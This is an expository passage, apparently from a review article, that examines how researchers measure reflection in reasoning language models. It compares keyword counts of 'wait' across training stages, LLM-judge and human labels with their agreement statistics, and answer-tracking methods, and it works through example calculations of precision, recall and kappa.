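Other teams replicated R1-Zero's training and interpreted their own word counts as DeepSeek had. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B for the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. They searched its responses for three groups of phrases: rechecking ("recheck", "rethink", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploration ("another way", "another approach", "hold on"). They called any response containing at least one of these phrases an "aha response". Reflection, correction and backtracking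 became more frequent by this measure, and the team concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify its own work.

The measure is much too permissive to support that conclusion, because a single "but" is enough to make a response an "aha response". It also rises with response length, even if the model uses the word at the same rate throughout training. If a model wrote "but" at random points, on average once per 1,000 tokens, about 39% of its 500-token responses would contain the word, compared with more than 99% of its 5,000-token responses. Kuaishou's model did write longer responses as training on mathematics progressed.

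Some of the examples in the paper are better evidence than the counts. In one, the model solves a problem by hand and then writes a program to check the solution. This meets the definition of verification regardless of the wording, because the program could have returned a different result. But the example doesn't show how often the model did this, or whether Qwen2.5-32B did it before RL. Liu and colleagues needed a separate category in their classifier for responses consisting only of Python code, which suggests that base models sometimes write programs without any RL.

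### Tracing "wait" through 120 models

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues measured how often models wrote "wait" before and after training. They covered 120 released or final models and compared each with its base model where one was available. For several models, they also sampled intermediate checkpoints.

The counts include "wait" in any spelling, with or without a capital letter or a comma. The search ran on text instead of tokens because models differ in how they split "Wait," and "wait" into tokens. The counts are per 1,000 generated tokens, which removes the direct effect of longer responses. Most of the figures come from MATH-500, a standard test set of 500 problems, with the prompt and sampling settings held constant within each series of checkpoints.

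Kou and colleagues treat "wait" as nearly absent when it occurs fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, or once in 20,000. Before evaluating the released zero-RL models, they set the criteria for saying that a run had introduced the word. The base model had to be below that rate and the trained model at or above it, and the lower end of the trained model's 95% interval had to be higher than the upper end of the base model's.

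They added another rule after measuring far lower accuracy for some models than the developers had published. A released model counts only if it reaches at least half its published accuracy and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. A rule added partway through a study deserves some suspicion, but this one makes little difference. "Wait" stays near absent in 17 of 18 runs with the rule and 22 of 23 without it.

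| Model | Training step | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after | "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | below 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
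| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuning on traces | 82.0% → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The 18 runs started from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. The few genuine uses by Mistral-Small-24B were all "But wait!" after the model had given its final answer.

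The accuracy gains may be inflated because some of the base models score badly only with a particular prompt. In Kou and colleagues' evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 16.9% of the problems before RL. Liu and colleagues tested the same base model on the same test set and got 69.0% with the question alone, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 0% with DeepSeek's. Much of the improvement to 76.0% may therefore come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. Kou and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The word was still nearly absent after zero-RL, but the prompt problem weakens the evidence that models can learn to reason much better without it.

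### The General-Reasoner exception

The one exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly at the start of apparent corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 under other sampling settings, always well above the threshold.

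With the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base ended just below the threshold, at 0.04. Kou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own recipe. The rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 after 100 steps, then fell to 0.03 by step 400. They suspect that "wait" was already latent in the base model, since Qwen's developers included extra reasoning and synthetic data in pretraining. The developers have not disclosed whether this data included reasoning traces.

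RL can reinforce a word that the base model almost never writes, because outcome RL samples a great deal of text. If a run generated 400 million tokens and the model wrote "wait" once in every 434,190, the word would appear more than 900 times. If the responses containing it were correct more often than others in their groups, training would make the word more likely. RL rarely introduced the word in these 18 runs, but nothing about RL prevents it from doing so. It is unclear why RL introduced the word with General-Reasoner and not with the others.

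### Where the word came from

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces usually introduces the word "wait". Of 14 such models whose base lacked it, 13 write it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens, ten times the threshold for near absence. The contrast with models trained without traces is clearest among models that share a base. Of three models derived from Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B write "wait" 3.25 and 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained without traces, hardly writes it. Some of the fine-tuned models, including QwQ-32B, also had RL afterwards, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

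The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was trained on traces from an updated DeepSeek-R1, but it opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" much more often than with "wait". If models take their markers from their training traces, as Kou and colleagues argue, different traces can produce a different vocabulary.

OLMo-3 has the most detailed record because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. During pretraining, the 7B model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, the rate was 4.03, and almost nine in ten occurrences opened a sentence. The mid-training data included reasoning traces, which the developers had added to prepare the model for RL. When outcome RL began, the model already wrote "wait" about as often as the distilled R1 models.

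In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the word's rate rose from 4.9 to 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 at the final checkpoint. The combined rate of the words on DeepSeek's ten-word list also rose, from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens. The OLMo-3 checkpoints show that the model had acquired the word before RL started. Someone who saw only the rise during RL might conclude that RL had created the habit, as others had concluded about R1-Zero.

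RL doesn't always amplify a word the base model already uses. MiMo-7B's rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under zero-RL. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times the base model's. In the released run, it was 1.58 times the base rate at the same step. In OLMo-3 Think, where RL followed fine-tuning on traces and preference training, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. The change therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model.

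### How sampling changes the counts

A marker word's rate per 1,000 tokens depends heavily on the sampling temperature. Lower temperatures make sampling favour the likeliest next token more strongly. At temperature 1.0, the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint writes "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, its rate rises to 76.5, while the base model's stays at 5.1. Kou and colleagues do not explain the jump. Repetition is a plausible cause, since low temperatures make loops more likely and this checkpoint often repeats the word back to back, as in "Wait, wait". At 0.6, 29.1% of its responses also reach the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the base model.

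The prompt can matter as much. The OLMo-3 base model writes "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, but only 0.03 times on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples in the prompt. Kou and colleagues' threshold would class the word as near absent at the lower rate. Worked examples without "wait" probably lead the model to continue in the same style. A low rate therefore shows only that a model rarely writes a word with a given prompt, not that it hasn't learned to use it.

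Excluding unfinished responses can reverse a trend. DeepScaleR-1.5B was made by further RL on a distilled R1 model. Its rate of "wait" over all responses falls from 5.04 before this RL to 4.15 after it, but the rate among finished responses rises from 3.65 to 4.07. This is probably because responses cut off at the length limit use "wait" a lot, and the model produces fewer such responses after RL.

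The same choice affects the figures for Qwen3.5, one of the newest families in the study. Post-training raises the 4B model's rate of "wait" from 1.15 to 3.82 per 1,000 tokens over all responses, but only from 1.18 to 1.68 in a second set of figures, which apparently covers finished responses. Across the family, post-training lowers the rate in the two smallest models and raises it in the two largest. All four base models already write "wait", at rates from 0.93 to 1.96, so zero-RL on any of them could not test whether RL introduces the word.

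### Why Qwen2.5 can reflect without "wait"

Liu and colleagues found reflective phrases in the output of Qwen2.5 base models, while Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of "wait". The two teams measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Liu and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 15 terms, such as "recheck" and "check again", but not "wait" | "wait" in any spelling |
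| Unit | Questions with reflection in at least one of eight responses | Occurrences per 1,000 tokens |
| Prompt for Qwen2.5 | The question alone, which suited these models best | The template from each RL recipe |
| Temperature | Ten settings | One per series, generally 1.0 for base models |
| Filter | Agreement between keywords and GPT-4o-mini | None for meaning |

The word lists alone could explain the difference, because they share no words. Liu and colleagues also found that model families tend to use different phrases. "Re-examine" and "verify again" are among the most common phrases in Qwen2.5's output but do not appear in DeepSeek's, while Llama models often write "think again". A family that rarely writes "wait" could easily use another phrase instead.

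The units also differ greatly in sensitivity. Suppose that 1 in 100 responses contains a reflective phrase and that the average response has 600 tokens. With eight responses per question, about 39 of the 500 questions (8%) would have at least one such response. The same model would write 0.017 phrases per 1,000 tokens, well under the threshold of 0.05. A team counting questions could accurately report reflection on dozens of them, while a team counting phrases per token could accurately call it nearly absent.

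The prompts and temperatures might contribute, but it is hard to tell how much. Qwen2.5's accuracy depends strongly on the template, and its phrasing may too. Sampling at ten temperatures gives uncommon phrases more chances to appear, although very high temperatures also produce rambling text, which GPT-4o-mini was instructed to exclude. The filter cannot explain why Liu and colleagues found more cases, because it only removes them.

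Kou and colleagues checked whether other phrases replaced "wait" after zero-RL. In three runs from Qwen2.5-Math, at least 99.6% of the sentence openings that matched their list of reflective forms, which includes "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", were "however". So no closer substitute for "wait" took over as a sentence opener in these runs. But the check covered only sentence openings in trained models, so it would miss "we should check again" in the middle of a sentence, and it does not show what the base models wrote.

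Qwen2.5 base models most likely use phrases such as "check again" occasionally and "wait" very seldom. Running both word lists on the same responses would confirm this, but neither team did so. If so, the two studies challenge different parts of the original claim. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some reflection predates RL, while Kou and colleagues' results suggest that "wait", the best-known marker of reflection, usually comes from training data.

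### What a count can establish

Counting a word before and after each stage of training can show when a model began to use it. The evidence is strongest for OLMo-3, where "wait" becomes about a hundred times more frequent between two stages of the same model's training. Even this count shows only the stage at which the increase happened, not which documents caused it. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because the models differ in more than their exposure to reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues also taught a model to write "wait" and then applied RL, which removed the word.

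It is still unclear where R1-Zero's "wait" came from. Kou and colleagues' RL runs involve models of up to 32 billion parameters, whereas V3-Base has 685 billion in the release that Liu and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues give no rate for "wait" because they left it off their keyword list. Their example about Pascal's triangle shows that V3-Base could use the word reflectively, but not how often it did. R1-Zero might therefore resemble OLMo-3, where RL increased the use of a word the base model already wrote regularly, or General-Reasoner, where a very rare word became fairly common. Measuring V3-Base's rate per 1,000 tokens, with R1-Zero's own prompt, would largely settle which. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that self-verification emerged during zero-RL on a trillion-parameter model but, as Kou and colleagues note, does not give the base model's rate either.

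These counts do not show whether a model acquired a behaviour. "Wait" is nearly absent throughout the Qwen2.5 runs, but models can check their results silently. The "however" that opens sentences in these models' outputs could introduce a correction, a contrast or a second case.

A large increase in a marker word is just as ambiguous. Kou and colleagues followed one problem through OLMo-3's RL training, using traces of roughly similar length. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times, the checkpoint at step 700 wrote it 16 times and the final checkpoint wrote it 36 times. In an early example the model used the word to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while in a late one it restated a value that was already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1").

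Over many traces, "wait" became a better signal of errors that Kou and colleagues had planted, although it also appeared more often when there was no error. That contrast alone is therefore not enough to show that the word had lost its meaning. The model may have reflected more and also used the word more loosely. Automated labels do not easily settle the matter, since one of the two LLM judges they tried got the direction of change in revisions wrong. Even before RL, the word did not always signal reflection. Human annotators read 27 occurrences from the mid-training checkpoint, where the counts clearly show the arrival of "wait", and judged only 15 to be reflective.

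## Keyword, model and human labels compared on the same text

People had to read those 27 uses of "wait" to find out that only 15 were reflective. Reading is slow, so most studies label traces with a word list or an LLM judge instead. Researchers can see where the labels differ by applying two or three of these methods to the same text.

A word list uses only the characters in a segment. LLM judges and human readers can also consider meaning, but only in whatever part of the trace the researchers show them. Comparing the labels therefore tests whether a category tracks what the model does only if at least one labeller saw enough of the trace and used a definition that doesn't depend on particular phrases.

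### Reflection keywords and judged behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues looked for their four behaviours by giving GPT-4o-mini a whole trace with a description of a behaviour and asking it to count the instances. In principle, this method can detect a check such as "84 ÷ 6 = 14", which contains no marker.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, adapted the method to follow ten base models through zero-RL. They used GPT-4o to label responses for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration, the last of which replaced backward chaining, and reported the share of OlympiadBench responses that contained each behaviour. They also compared ways of tracking reflection, and concluded that reflection keywords correlate only weakly with behaviours such as reflection and verification.

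Model labels and keyword counts differ widely for Mistral-Small-24B. By GPT-4o's labels, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of Mistral's responses to about 50% during training. Kou and colleagues searched the released model's output for "wait" and found 7 matches in 1.5 million tokens. They used different problems (MATH-500), but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A weak correlation does not show which measure is wrong. For this model, a published example supports the GPT-4o judge over the keyword search. After training, the model substituted its first solution into the original expression, found that it failed a condition, wrote "let's try another possibility" and reached the correct answer. This is verification followed by backtracking, and a search for "wait" would miss it. But "let's try another possibility" is a stock phrase too, so the example doesn't show that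 GPT-4o would have labelled the behaviour the same way without it.

Longer responses are also more likely to contain a given behaviour, just as they are more likely to contain a given keyword. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common, while responses grew from around 300 to over 1,200 tokens. The model may therefore have verified no more often per token than before. Length is a much poorer explanation for Mistral-Small-24B. If 1% of its responses had contained verification at the start, responses would have had to become about 69 times as long for that share to reach 50% at a constant rate per token.

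The Qwen2.5 models hardly write "wait" before or after zero-RL. Yet in Zeng and colleagues' GPT-4o labels, the behaviours were already frequent in the 7B and 32B base models and changed little during training. If those labels are correct, these models already reflected without writing "wait".

### Judges that receive a word list

An LLM judge is independent of keywords only if its instructions don't rely on them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how easily weaker models can follow the traces of stronger ones. They counted backtracking as one sign that a trace is hard to follow. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read whole traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, and listed the steps where each trace backtracked.

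The prompt defines backtracking by its function, as abandoning or revising an earlier step in favour of a new one. It then lists indicators for the judge to look for, beginning with keywords such as "But", "Wait", "Alternatively", "However", "Hmm" and "Another". A judge could follow the definition and reject a "but" that merely introduces a contrast, or it could treat the keyword as sufficient, since the prompt presents it as an indicator in its own right. The labels alone do not show which it did.

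The rubric for logic puzzles is stricter. It also lists phrases, including "Actually" and "On second thought", but requires a clear pivot that discards an earlier line of reasoning. The mathematics rubric excludes minor arithmetic corrections, so a trace that replaces 74 with 84 and carries on would not count as backtracking, even if "wait" precedes the correction.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, made a keyword a formal requirement. They labelled more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models at successive stages of RL, looking for what they call reasoning shifts. To count as a shift, a passage must contain an explicit cue and also make a material revision, such as rejecting a hypothesis, changing method or resolving a contradiction.

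Their procedure works as follows:

1. A program extracts the model's reasoning and keeps at most 4,096 characters.
2. It searches for cues from a long list. If it finds none, the trace is labelled "no shift" and never reaches the judge.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o receives the reasoning, the cues that the program found and the position of the first one. It decides whether a material revision took place.
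4. An uncertain or unreadable verdict counts as "no shift".

The second requirement makes this measure much better than a keyword count. A trace that contains "wait" and repeats itself passes the keyword search but should fail at the third step. The instructions to GPT-4o also exclude hedging and rhetorical transitions. By this measure, only about 6.3% of traces contain a shift.

However, the procedure cannot detect a shift that has no cue. As a check, people read 100 responses without cues, all from the 1.5B Qwen model on MATH-500, and found no shifts. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If nine traces in ten had no cue, a 3% rate among them would add 2.7 percentage points to the 6.3%, and the procedure would be missing 30% of all shifts. The check also provides little evidence about small corrections, because annotators were told to count only changes of method, not arithmetic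 fixes.

The prompts may also have tied cues to shifts. In the crossword task, the system prompt told the model to begin any reconsideration with "Wait, we need to reconsider." A model that follows this instruction will rarely reconsider without saying so, but its behaviour is weak evidence about models without the instruction.

### Agreement with human readers

Six volunteers labelled 20 traces so that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro could compare GPT-4o's labels with human ones. The volunteers did not know which model had produced a trace or whether its answer was correct. Their instructions said that cue words alone do not count.

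Raw agreement, the share of items that two labellers put in the same category, can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose two labellers each choose 2.5% of traces at random and call them shifts. They will agree on about 95% of traces, nearly always because both said "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

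| Comparison | Traces | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the human majority | 20 | 90.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o and individual humans, average | 20 | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Pairs of humans, average | 20 | 70.3% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o with five differently worded prompts | 500 per checkpoint | 98.3–98.8% | 0.66–0.77 |

GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 18 of the 20 traces. The reported kappa of about 0.79 implies about 51% agreement by chance, since *κ* = (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51). With so few traces, one more disagreement would have reduced kappa to about 0.69.

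GPT-4o agreed with a typical volunteer slightly better (0.51) than the volunteers agreed with one another (0.42), so it may be a reasonable substitute for a volunteer. Its 0.79 agreement with the majority vote is not comparable with the 0.42, because a majority vote removes many of the individual volunteers' errors. The volunteers disagreed on about three traces in ten, even with a written rubric and worked examples, so it is hard to validate any automatic label closely against theirs.

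One of the 20 items shows why the labels might disagree. The model has to find how many values *a* can take if *a* is less than *b*, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. It first derives *a* = *b* = 210. It then notes that *a* must be smaller than *b*, considers other combinations of exponents and concludes that there are infinitely many values. GPT-4o called this a shift. The trace resolves a contradiction, which is enough under GPT-4o's instructions. The volunteers had to look for a change of method, and it is less clear that the model made one. The only phrase in the trace that seems to match the cue list is "cannot be", which occurs in an ordinary deduction.

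Shifts are rare, so chance alone would produce about 95% agreement in the last row of the table, and the observed 98.3% gives a kappa of only 0.66. Unlike the other three rows, this row is for agreement between versions of the same prompt. It shows that rewording the instructions makes little difference, but not that the instructions identify the right traces, because every version required an explicit cue.

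Roytburg and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 60 traces. Kappa was 0.71 for whether a trace contained any backtracking and only 0.23 for the exact number of backtracking steps. The second figure is low partly because kappa, when used on counts, treats a disagreement between 5 and 6 steps as no better than one between 0 and 6. It was also unclear to the annotators what counts as a backtracking step, since a trace that suggests four approaches in a row may have backtracked four times, once or not at all.

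The judge's counts did put traces in a similar order to the annotators' counts, with an overall rank correlation of 0.72. Roytburg and colleagues use the counts to rank models, and the ranking barely changed when they took a majority vote among three Gemini judges. These results are decent support for ranking models this way, but weaker support for labels on individual segments. The validation compared how many steps the labellers found, not which steps, and two labellers can both find three backtracking steps in a trace but choose different ones.

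### A judge that reversed a trend

Kou and colleagues wanted to know whether OLMo-3 revised its reasoning more or less often as RL progressed. Revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences, according to their main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To check this result, they took 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint, which is step 1,900 in the paper's appendix but the last checkpoint in the main text. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on a label without seeing any suggested answer.

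Kou and colleagues stratified the sample, drawing sentences separately from groups with and without a marker, and with and without a match from a rule-based detector. They then weighted each group by its share of all sentences to estimate how common revisions were.

| Labeller | Base model | Late checkpoint | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
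| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

One judge reproduced the experts' trend and the other reversed it, even though their kappas were similar and many researchers would accept either value.

Part of the explanation is that kappa pools all the errors, whereas a trend depends on where they fall. If a fraction *p* of sentences revise something, a judge will report the rate

*r = s p + f (1 − p)*,

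where *s* is the share of real revisions that it detects and *f* is the share of other sentences that it wrongly labels as revisions. If *s* and *f* stay the same during training and *s* is larger than *f*, the reported rate rises whenever the true rate rises. A constant error can distort the size of a trend but not its direction.

The main judge's errors must therefore have changed. If we take the expert estimates at face value, *f* was at least 25% for the base model and at most about 15% at the late checkpoint, whatever share of the real revisions the judge detected. Kou and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the judge overcounting revisions in the base model's text. Why the judge did so is unclear.

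The weighting is the rest of the explanation. A hypothetical audit of 15 sentences from each of four groups shows how much a few errors can matter.

| | Base, marker | Base, no marker | Late, marker | Late, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the checkpoint's sentences | 4% | 96% | 20% | 80% |
| Revisions according to experts | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Revisions according to the judge | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

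If the judge and the experts agree on every sentence with a marker, they disagree on only 5 of the 60 sentences, and kappa is 0.79. But the experts' weighted rate rises from 1.3% to 17.3%, while the judge's falls from 26.9% to 12.0%. The judge's four false positives among the base model's unmarked sentences cause most of the difference. Each of those sentences represents 6.4% of everything the base model wrote, but standard kappa counts it the same as any other sentence.

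The same arithmetic makes the expert trend uncertain. The 95% interval for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, and one more revision among the base model's unmarked sentences could have raised that model's estimate several-fold. The audit is strong evidence that the main judge's trend is unreliable, but only weak evidence that revisions became more common. Kou and colleagues treat the audit as descriptive. They also moved the results that relied on the main judge out of the main text, following a rule they had set beforehand.

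The experts settled each label by discussion, so the audit also doesn't measure how much they would have disagreed working separately. The kappa of 0.42 between d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's volunteers suggests that such disagreement could matter, although the volunteers and the experts had different training and tasks.

Kou and colleagues' two earlier audits show that the main judge can also miss revisions. One covered 40 passages that followed a word the researchers had inserted into a trace. The judge found only 26.8% of the revisions there, though it correctly rejected 93.9% of the passages without one. Because it missed most revisions in these passages but reported far too many in another kind of text, no single correction factor would fix its labels.

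The other audit covered 59 sentences, and the main judge's kappa was 0.19. Revisions were rare in this sample, which can make kappa low even when labellers agree on nearly everything. Kou and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that is less sensitive to rare categories. AC1 was 0.79 for these sentences, so their low kappa was largely due to the rarity of revisions. For the 40 passages, where revisions were common, AC1 was 0.34 and kappa was 0.30, so the low kappa there reflects real errors.

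Labels that ignore wording can still be inaccurate. Kou and colleagues also wrote a detector that looks for a change in a calculated value without using any marker. Another language model checked 50 passages the detector had flagged and confirmed a changed value in only 5.

### When keywords and judges agree

Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, the team labelled reasoning steps with GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. The team concluded that its annotation was reliable.

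These are raw percentages for three categories (reflection, backtracking and other), and their meaning depends on how common each category is. If two methods each label 90% of steps as other, 8% as reflection and 2% as backtracking, they will agree on about 82% of steps by chance. Agreement of 85% would then correspond to a kappa of 0.18. If the shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, the same agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.72.

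Even a high kappa would not validate the labels. Kappa is calculated only from the labels, and it corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement caused by shared cues. If a keyword list and a judge both label a step as reflection whenever it contains "wait" or "let me check", they will agree on every step and kappa will be 1, whether 90% of the steps labelled reflection check something or only 10% do.

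Agreement between two methods is good evidence when they are likely to make different errors. These judges saw one step at a time, so they may well have made the same errors as the keyword list. Their prompt also defined reflection partly as stating uncertainty, which is often a matter of phrasing. The agreement therefore shows that a keyword search can approximately replace these judges, but not whether either method finds steps where the model reflects.

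A better test would calculate agreement with human readers separately for segments with and without markers. Among segments that all contain "wait", a judge that relies on the word would label every segment as reflection and have a kappa of 0, while a judge that recognises checks should still agree with readers. Pooling the segments hides this difference, because much of the agreement can come from separating marked segments from unmarked ones.

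### The precision and recall of a word list

The strongest evidence for keywords comes from people reading the matches. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, detected backtracking with a regular expression (a search pattern) for "wait", "mistake", "error", "incorrect", "recalculate", "revisit" and similar forms. Theron read 100 random matches and judged 94 to be genuine self-correction or recalculation. Most of the other 6 were harmless phrases such as "let me rewrite the equation".

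A precision of 94% is far above the 15 in 27 that Kou and colleagues' annotators found for "wait", but both the word lists and the texts differ. In Theron's experiment, many of the models had just received a low confidence rating for their work, an instruction to re-examine it, or a statement that a step contained an error. Models in that situation often reconsider, so a word associated with reconsidering usually marks a real case of it.

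A pattern's precision can vary greatly with how common corrections are in the text, even if its match rates stay the same. Suppose a pattern matches half of all passages that correct something and 2% of those that don't. If half of the passages correct something, 96% of the matches will be corrections. If only 5% do, 57% will be. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence about Theron's continuations, but it doesn't carry over to ordinary traces.

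Reading matches also cannot measure recall, the share of corrections that the pattern finds. Theron did not measure recall, but other results in the paper put a limit on it. In one condition, Qwen2.5-7B continued from just after its own first error, with its original confidence rating kept. It reached the correct answer in 21.4% of continuations, but only 1.4% of continuations contained a match, so at most one in 15 of these recoveries contained one. Some recoveries may have come from errors that cancelled out, or from steps that Theron's automated judge wrongly marked as errors. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B probably made many corrections that the pattern missed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 13.4% and 7.7%, so the pattern could have found more than half of that model's recoveries.

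### A stratified audit of markers

To estimate both precision and recall, someone has to read segments with and without markers. Suppose a set of traces contains 10,000 segments, 1,000 with a marker and 9,000 without. A reader takes 100 at random from each group, looks at the surrounding trace and finds that 40 of the marked segments and 5 of the unmarked ones check or revise something.

| | With marker | Without marker | Total |
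|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Segments read | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Functional segments found | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Estimated functional segments | 400 | 450 | 850 |

The marker's precision is 40%, and its recall is 400 / (400 + 450), or about 47%. An unmarked segment is only an eighth as likely to be functional as a marked one, but there are so many unmarked segments that they contain more than half of the checks and revisions.

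The result would be very different without the weights. Of the 45 functional segments that the reader found, 40 had a marker, which gives an unweighted recall of 89%. This figure applies only to the sample, because half of its segments have markers, compared with only a tenth of those in the traces.

The recall estimate is also very uncertain. Finding 5 functional segments in a sample of 100 unmarked ones is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, or roughly 200 to 1,000 functional segments among all the unmarked ones. So recall could be as low as 28% or as high as 67%, even if the estimate of 400 functional marked segments is exact. If the reader checked 400 unmarked segments and found 20 functional ones, the recall range would narrow to between 37% and 58%. Extra reading is therefore most useful among the unmarked segments.

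To study a change during training, researchers would have to repeat the audit at each checkpoint, because the number of markers and the share that are functional can both change. At least two people should label the segments independently, without knowing which checkpoint each one came from. An LLM judge could then label many more segments, if researchers measured its errors separately for each checkpoint and for segments with and without markers. Kou and colleagues' audit of 60 sentences, spread over two checkpoints and several groups, was large enough to expose an unreliable judge but too small to measure the trend precisely.

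## What happens to the answer after a marker appears

Labels depend on how a person or a model reads the text, but a program can detect when a model changes its answer without having to interpret words like "wait". Several teams have therefore tracked the answer from beginning to end in unedited traces.

### Reflection as the text between two answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, define reflection without using any marker words. They split each trace at its line breaks and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out every line that contains a candidate answer. A line also counts if the answer follows from it by a trivial last step. The extractor has to identify what quantity the problem asks for, but it doesn't have to solve the problem. Everything between two successive candidates is one reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 candidates from 100 traces,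 but this check could not reveal candidates the extractor had missed.

A rule-based program then marks each candidate right or wrong. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a right answer replaces a wrong one. The model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another.

Kang and colleagues applied this method to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also produced more candidates on easy problems than on hard ones.

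The 2% is a share of all reflections rather than of mistakes, so even a perfect checker could have a figure this low. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and writes six candidate answers for each, a first answer and five reflections, which makes 500 reflections in total. Its first answer is right on 90 problems, and the first reflection corrects the error on each of the other ten. Accuracy rises by 10 points, yet only 10 of the 500 reflections, or 2%, are corrective. The real models were far from perfect checkers, but the evidence for this is how little their accuracy rose rather than their low share of corrective reflections.

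A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that the rest of the trace corrects. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer as Qwen3-8B wrote it, and ended the reasoning there. The last column below is a rough estimate of the share corrected, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Test set | Accuracy, stopped at first candidate | Accuracy, full trace | Errors removed by the rest of the trace (net) |
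|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

On MATH-500, stopping early lowers accuracy by only 3 points, but it more than doubles the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On the harder sets, the reasoning after the stopping point removes between a seventh and a fifth of the errors. These shares may be too high, because the detector sometimes makes mistakes and could stop the model before it has a real candidate answer. Still, later reflection seems to matter more than the 2% figure implies, especially on problems the model can nearly always solve.

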